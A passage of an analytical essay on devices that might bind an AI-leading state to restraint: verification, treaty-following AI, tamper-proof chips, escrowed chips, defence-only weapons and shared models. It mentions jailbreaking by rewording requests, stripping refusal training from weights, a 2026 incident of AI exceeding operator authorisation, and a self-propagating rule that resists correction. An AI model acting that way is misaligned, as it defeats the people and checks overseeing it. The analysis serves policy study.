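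American actions probably worry China more than these remarks do. On 16 November, three days before the summit, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Bessent insisted that the military understanding had nothing to do with the competition. The two are harder to separate from China's side, because the same government was offering caution in the use of AI while trying to prolong its own lead.

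China objected to the rules and warned of countermeasures, but on 24 November it extended its suspension of export curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals used in chips and military equipment. The Straits Times describes this as a sign that China wants to preserve the trade truce for now while keeping its options open. China's own restraint is hard to judge too. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so they can act before an adversary does.

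In Shenzhen, Trump assured Xi that as long as the two of them were in charge, "we are never going to have a problem", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Many Chinese specialists seem to have noticed that this assurance depends on both men staying in power. *Foreign Affairs*, Minval Politika's Russian-language summary of an essay in the American journal of that name, reports an unspoken consensus in Beijing that American hostility will return when Trump leaves office, if not before.

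## Which devices could bind a state that leads in AI?

Trump's assurance to Xi covers only the years in which both men hold power. A technical or material device might last longer, because every later leader would face the same penalty or physical limit. Patell and Guest describe several such devices. Some would penalize a state for breaking its promise, and others would foreclose the option of breaking it. They think the United States is very unlikely to accept the boldest of these today, and they don't claim that it should. Almost every device would reassure the rival only if the rival could check that it worked.

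### How could a rival check?

An inspector has to confirm that a state's reports of its AI work are accurate, that the reported work follows the rules, and that the state isn't doing other AI work in secret. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into four ways of cheating.

- The state lies about what its computers did.
- It reports the work honestly and hopes that nobody notices a violation.
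- It does secret work in a data centre that inspectors know about.
- It builds a data centre that they don't know about.

A state that wants to cheat will choose the method that inspectors are least likely to detect. Suppose inspectors have a 95% chance of catching a false report, a 90% chance of spotting a violation in an honest report, an 80% chance of detecting secret work in a known data centre and a 30% chance of finding a hidden data centre. The state will build the hidden data centre, so the system is only about 30% effective, and better tests of declared models would not raise that figure.

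To check a state's report of its AI work, inspectors could rerun random segments of a model's training and see whether they get roughly the same result. They could also measure a data centre's electricity use and compare it with what the reported work would need. To find hidden data centres, they could track a sample of chips from the factory until they are destroyed. Satellite images would help too, though a state might build them underground or even underwater.

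Large projects are also hard to keep secret. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini, any of whom might talk to an inspector or a foreign spy. But AI is taking over more of this work, so a project close to a decisive advantage might need far fewer people, leaving fewer who could reveal it when the rival most needs to know.

Inspection can also reveal secrets. Baker and colleagues, citing the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, note that governments have historically insisted on inspection methods that don't leak information dangerous to their security. For AI, the most sensitive information is a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so a leading state that let its rival inspect everything to prove its restraint might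 lose its lead.

One way round this is a small computing centre that both sides guard. The inspecting government supplies and secures the machines, while the inspected government controls what leaves the building. The model goes in, and only a short answer comes out, such as whether the model passed a test. Human inspectors who needed to see more could volunteer to stay in isolation, an idea that Baker and colleagues take from Ben Harack and others' 2025 work on verification.

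Baker and colleagues think states could eventually build six largely independent layers of verification. Three use hardware in or around AI chips, and the other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and spying. Governments could start on the human layers fairly soon, though nobody knows how well these would work against a determined state. States will probably be able to evade the hardware layers until researchers make much more progress.

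Inspectors can check whether a state obeys a limit on the computing power used to train a model, but even with perfect verification, someone first has to find a limit that would keep the rival safe. The verification methods are also meant for work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months, and dangerous work may need less than that as AI becomes more efficient.

### AI systems that refuse to help

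If the leading state depended on AI to attack or subjugate others, AI systems that reliably refused to help would prevent it from doing so. The specifications discussed earlier, which would require AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty, are a modest step toward this. On their own they are mostly a signal, because the government that adopts them can also change them.

In *Treaty-Following AI* (2025), Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi propose AI systems that comply with treaties. According to *Mind The Gap* (2026), a paper on law and AI agents, such a system would loyally follow its users' instructions but refuse any action that violated a chosen treaty. Before acting, it would spend some computing time checking whether its plan was legal. *Mind The Gap* objects that this design is hard to reconcile with the probabilistic nature of the underlying models.

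That matters because a government can keep asking. If a system refuses 99% of forbidden requests and officials reword the request each time, they have a 63% chance of getting what they want within 100 tries, assuming the attempts are independent. Patell and Guest point out that users have often persuaded AI systems to do things their developers tried to prevent.

The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face also shows that AI systems can go beyond what their operators authorised, though one incident cannot show how often this happens. But systems that stay within limits when their operators want them to are not enough for a promise of restraint, because a government that meant to break its promise would try to defeat those limits.

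The leading state might not need clever wording to get past a model's refusals, because anyone with the model's weights can cheaply undo much of the training that makes it refuse. The rival would therefore have to verify that the leading state had not altered the model since the last inspection, and that no altered copy existed elsewhere, such as in a hidden data centre.

AI systems also help build their successors. Patell and Guest consider a rule under which each system would help develop a new one only if the new system carried the same rule. They expect this to be extremely difficult, and dangerous if it worked. Developers want to be able to correct an AI system whose goals turn out to be wrong, and this rule is designed to make that harder. Someone could use the same method to make bad principles permanent.

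An AI system that never broke its rule might still help the leading state dominate. Suppose it improves an underwater sensor for marine biologists, and the navy later uses the sensor to find the rival's submarines. The AI had no reason to refuse, because nobody asked it to do anything aggressive, and the navy can use the sensor without the AI's help. A rule broad enough to prevent this would block much useful science.

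### Limits built into the chips

Since software is easy to copy and change, some researchers would put the limits into hardware. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that can read everything going in and out. The second processor could confirm, for example, that a model's training stayed below a certain amount of computing, without revealing the details of the chip's work. If someone tried to open the case, the device would erase the secret key it uses to sign these reports, and it could also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

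The processor could also enforce rules, stopping the chip if someone tried to train too large a model. States could set it to reject any rule change without cryptographic signatures from several governments. The chips would then keep enforcing the agreement even if a new president denounced it, which was not true of any of the treaties discussed so far.

It could also give a weaker rival some leverage. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a mutual veto in which each group of states could disable much of the others' AI computing by withholding an operating licence. They don't expect states to use the veto regularly, but it would let a state that has fallen behind negotiate for a slower pace or a share of the technology. They compare it to a less explosive version of MAIM. The veto would give the weaker state something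 close to the hold that Schelling's kidnapper needed over his prisoner.

The leading state would immediately see that a rival able to switch off its computers could also blackmail it. Patell and Guest raise the more general concern that if the United States became able to bind itself, adversaries might press it for commitments well beyond respect for their sovereignty.

Chips also can't detect what people intend to do with the results of a computation. A search for flaws in a computer network looks the same whether the chips' owner plans to repair the flaws or exploit them, so chips can't directly enforce a rule like "do not subjugate other countries." The agreement would have to limit something a chip can measure, such as the total computing used to train a model, and better algorithms would gradually let states do more within that limit.

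A state that can make its own advanced chips can leave the agreement by producing unrestricted ones. This would take time. Aarne and Petrie note that no single state currently has the whole supply chain for the most advanced chips. Other states would probably see the new production and could respond before it changed the balance of power.

Petrie and colleagues report a simple model of whether states would stay. An agreement looks stable if

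- leaving it would give a state at most a 75% chance of winning the race
- the states think uncontrolled development carries at least a 10% chance of catastrophe
- they value winning at less than about 1.5 times what the agreement gives them.

These figures are near the limit at which a state would gain by leaving the agreement. If the agreement is worth 1, and both losing the race and catastrophe are worth 0, leaving is worth roughly 1.01. That is the chance of avoiding catastrophe (90%) times the chance of winning (75%) times the value of winning (1.5). If the chance of winning were 95% and winning were worth 3, leaving would be worth about 2.6. The agreement would collapse when one state came within reach of a decisive advantage that it valued highly.

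That state might not have to leave openly. If it secretly found a way to break the locks, it could unlock its own chips while everyone else obeyed the rules. The state with the best AI would presumably have the best chance of finding such a flaw. Aarne and Petrie point out that it could also withhold its signature from any change to the rules.

Existing hardware gives a leading state reason to hope it could defeat the security of chips meant to bind it. Baker and colleagues report that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke the security of an Intel component that had a high security certification. According to Intel, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own security technologies and those of its competitor AMD. Flaws built into a chip can be impossible to repair, and replacing four million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

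Parts of the technology already exist. Several companies sell or have announced chips with confidential computing, which lets people process data without exposing it to whoever owns the machine. Britain's AI Security Institute has used it to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined. Petrie and colleagues expect full protection against governments to take several more years.

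### A deposit that the leading state could lose

In an escrow arrangement, the leading state would hand valuable assets to a third party and lose them if it broke its promise. This is Quek's reducible cost, and the penalty would not change what the state is able to do. The rival could count what the third party held and would not have to inspect any software.

The difficulty is deciding how much to deposit. Suppose the leading state has an annual output of $30 trillion and deposits $1 trillion, or 3.3% of it. The table shows what happens to that deposit over ten years at different rates of growth.

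| Annual growth | Output after ten years | The $1 trillion deposit as a share of output | Deposit needed to keep the share at 3.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $40 trillion | 2.5% | $1.3 trillion |
| 10% | $78 trillion | 1.3% | $2.6 trillion |
| 30% | $414 trillion | 0.24% | $13.8 trillion |

At 3% growth, losing the deposit would still hurt the leading state. At 30%, which some people think advanced AI could make possible, the state would earn it back in about a day. Patell and Guest suggest adding to the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as treasured historical artefacts. Adding to the deposit works only if the leading state keeps paying, and it would have the least reason to pay just before breaking its promise. Artefacts would hold their value, but few leaders would give up world domination to recover them.

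The leading state might also take the deposit back by force. In the earlier game, an aggressive leader gained 60 by exploiting the advantage. If s is the chance that this leader recovers the deposit, then a deposit of m deters exploitation only if

m × (1 − s) ≥ 60

If the state has no chance of taking its deposit back, a deposit of 60 is enough. If the chance is 50%, the deposit has to be 120, and if it is 90%, the deposit has to be 600. A decisive advantage would push that chance towards 100%, since a state that can defeat its rival can probably also overpower a neutral country holding the deposit.

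The third party could make the arrangement more likely to work by destroying the deposited assets as soon as it detected an attack. The leading state would then have to strike the rival and seize the assets at the same moment. But the third party would also need the courage to destroy them just after seeing what the leading state had done to the rival.

Patell and Guest think computer chips might be a good deposit. The leading state could keep a large number of them in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. It would lose them if it broke its word. Because it could still use the chips, it could leave them there indefinitely, and the rival would not have to worry about what happens after the deposit is returned.

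The leading state would also need to add to the chips it kept abroad as its total grew. If it had four million chips and kept one million of them abroad, it would be risking a quarter of its computing power. If it then expanded to 40 million chips and left the same million abroad, it would be risking a fortieth. An agreement could set the share of chips to be kept abroad instead of the number, but the rival would then have to know how many chips the leading state had at home.

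More seriously, the chips may matter most before the leading state gains its military advantage. Once AI has designed the new weapons and factories have built them, the state could lose a quarter of its computers and still win the war.

If the leading state refused to leave a deposit abroad permanently, it could agree to leave one there until a fixed number of years after its AI passed some threshold. The rival would be fairly safe only until then, but it could use the time to catch up or negotiate something better.

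### Weapons that only defend, and penalties that trigger themselves

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Eric Drexler proposed "active shields", weapons with built-in limits on their offensive use. The simplest limits are geographical. For example, a missile could carry a device that disabled it when it entered the rival's airspace. A more ambitious weapon would fire only after detecting an attack, so its owner could not use it to strike first. Permissive action links, the locks that stop people from firing nuclear weapons without authorisation, are a partial precedent, but they restrain individual officers and leave the government free to fire.

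The rival would need to know that the limits on the leading state's weapons were real, that nobody had removed them, and that the state had no large stock of unrestricted weapons. It would also have to trust the weapons to identify correctly who had attacked whom. The owner would have a motive to fake an attack so that its weapons would fire, and the rival would have a motive to hide a real one so that they wouldn't. Patell and Guest note that each side would therefore argue for whatever conditions it secretly knew how to fake. A geographical limit is easier to agree on because the weapon only has to detect its own location.

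Aarne and Petrie suggest that an AI-controlled drone might one day be trained to tell offence from defence and refuse to take part in an attack. They call this one of their most speculative ideas. Even if the training worked, the owner might replace the drone's chip with an unrestricted one as soon as a war began.

Some defensive weapons would alarm the rival even if they worked perfectly. A missile defence that fires only at incoming missiles obeys the rule, but it could also shield an attacker from retaliation, as Soviet leaders feared Reagan's programme would. Aarne and Petrie therefore consider a separate promise not to develop technology that would undermine other states' nuclear deterrents. An agreement could name missile defences, as the ABM Treaty did, but not a method of finding submarines that nobody has invented yet. Inspectors might have to monitor the leading state's entire research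 system to rule out work on such a method.

A device could punish a first strike automatically instead of preventing it. Patell and Guest give the example of a switch that would cut the power to important military data centres if sensors detected an American first strike. One advantage over escrow is that nobody would have to find the courage to act.

The UN's sanctions on Iran offer an imperfect precedent. Under the Security Council resolution that endorsed the 2015 nuclear agreement, any participant could notify the Council of a serious breach. The sanctions would then return after a set period unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Because the veto applied only to that resolution, a permanent member could use it to bring the sanctions back but not to block their return.

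The snapback of UN sanctions in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal was only partly automatic, because a government had to start the process and other governments had to enforce the sanctions. It also threatened Iran, which was much weaker than the governments that could punish it. A shut-off switch meant to punish the leading state would sit in that state's own data centres, under its control. The state might have years to work out how to bypass the switch, and it could also build new systems without one.

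False alarms are another danger. If the sensors had a one in 10,000 chance of a false alarm each day, the chance of at least one over ten years would be about 31%. Each one would disable part of the country's defences, and the rival might cause one deliberately and then attack. Letting a human cancel the penalty would reduce these risks, but an aggressive leader could cancel it too. Locking the systems for a month would reduce the harm from a false alarm, but an aggressive leader would accept that penalty more readily.

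### Sharing the technology before anyone has won

The leading state could avoid much of this trouble by not getting too far ahead. Aarne and Petrie distinguish a sovereignty guarantee, under which a state may pull ahead but promises not to threaten others, from a balance-of-power guarantee, under which it agrees not to pull far ahead. They expect a leading state to prefer the sovereignty guarantee because it keeps most of the benefits of its lead. A state that is falling behind has reason to demand a balance-of-power guarantee early, while it still has the military and economic strength to bargain.

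Sharing the benefits of AI, such as medicines or cheap access to models, is the mildest version. It doesn't bind the leading state, but it gives the rival more to lose by attacking. In the earlier game, the rival would lose 10 from a war and 100 from exploitation, so it waited if the chance of exploitation was at most 10%. If peace also brought it benefits worth 5, that limit would rise to about 14%, and benefits worth 20 would raise it to 25%. The limit rises only if the rival believes the benefits will continue, and a dominant state could stop providing them.

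The chips that Petrie and colleagues propose could make it harder for the leading state to take back technology it has shared. The state could place a working copy of its model on these secure chips in the rival's territory. The rival could use the copy privately and indefinitely, but it couldn't extract the weights or remove the safeguards. Reagan had no comparable way to back his offer to share missile defences.

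A shared model will soon be out of date, though. The leading state could stop sharing just before an important advance, or share its second-best model and hide the best one. To verify that a shared model is the best one, the rival would need to know about all the leading state's other models.

A joint project would leave states with less to hide. Aarne and Petrie describe an arrangement in which states would move all the most advanced AI development into a single international project and use secure chips to check that nobody was running another one. They call this a significant political demand at present but think it might develop from sharing or vetoes. The host country could seize the project's machines and staff, so the other members might want to spread them across several countries.

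States could also agree to keep their armed forces at roughly their present size, without restricting AI. This would resemble the 1922 naval treaty, and states might be able to verify it without new technology. It would work well if a lead in AI were dangerous mainly because it let a state build enormous fleets of drones. It would do little to limit cyberattacks or persuasion, and civilian drones might be easy to convert to military use.

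Agreements like these should be easiest to reach before anyone knows who will lead. Suppose the winner of the race would gain 60 and the loser would lose 100, while an agreement to share would leave both at 0. A state that has a probability p of winning can expect

60p − 100(1 − p)

from racing. At even odds this is −20, so both states should prefer the agreement. Once one of them has more than a 62.5% chance of winning, it would rather race. Both might also refuse because they were overconfident. If each believed it had a 70% chance, each would expect to gain 12 from a race that would in fact cost them 40 between them.

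States are more willing to sign an agreement before they know who will win, but signing early doesn't make the winner keep it. Once the winner is known, it has the same 60 to gain by breaking the agreement. Early agreements are therefore most useful if states use the time to install something that will still restrain the winner later, such as chips whose rules no single government can change. Trump's claim that the United States leads "by a lot" suggests that Washington may already think its chance of winning is too high to make sharing the gains worthwhile.

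### How ready are the devices, and would they fail together?

No government could adopt any of these devices today and expect it to bind a state with a decisive advantage, but some are much closer to existing practice than others.

| Device | What exists now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI that refuses to help | Written specifications and training that often works | Refusals that survive deliberate tampering, and a way to bind successors |
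| Limits built into chips | Confidential computing and small pilots | Tamper-proofing that can resist governments, and a design that rivals trust |
| Chips held abroad as a deposit | Chips and data centres abroad | A host with the right, the means and the nerve to destroy them |
| Defence-only weapons | Locks against unauthorised use | Reliable recognition of an attack, and proof that no other weapons exist |
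| Automatic penalties | The UN's procedure for restoring sanctions | A trigger that neither side can fake or disconnect |
| Irrevocable sharing of models | Ordinary access to other countries' models | Secure chips, and proof that nobody is hiding a better model |
| A joint international project | Only proposals | Political agreement |

Placing chips on foreign soil probably requires the least new technology, and building defence-only weapons that can identify who started a war requires the most. But a device that is easy to build may still be too weak to make a promise credible. Moving a few thousand chips abroad, for example, would give up so little that an aggressive leader could do it too.

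As with the domestic safeguards discussed earlier, several imperfect devices help most if they fail independently. In verification, one layer can also protect another. For example, a government would need engineers to sabotage the locks on its chips, and Baker and colleagues point out that any of those engineers might tell an inspector.

The power shift could make these devices fail together, because one very capable AI system might find flaws in the chips, replace the engineers who would have reported violations, plan the seizure of a deposit and invent weapons that no agreement covers.

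Suppose the leading state adopts four devices, any one of which would stop exploitation if it worked, and each has a 30% chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance that all four fail is less than 1%. Now suppose that 20 percentage points of each device's 30% come from a shared risk that the leading state's AI becomes good enough to defeat every device at once. The chance that all four fail is then just over 20%, and adding more devices would hardly change it.

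The extra devices could still prevent a war. If the rival thinks there is a 40% chance that the leader is aggressive, a single device leaves a 12% chance of exploitation, which is above the 10% at which the rival attacks. Four devices reduce it to about 8%, so the rival waits. But if the chance of all the devices failing at once were above 25%, no number of them would bring the chance of exploitation below 10%.
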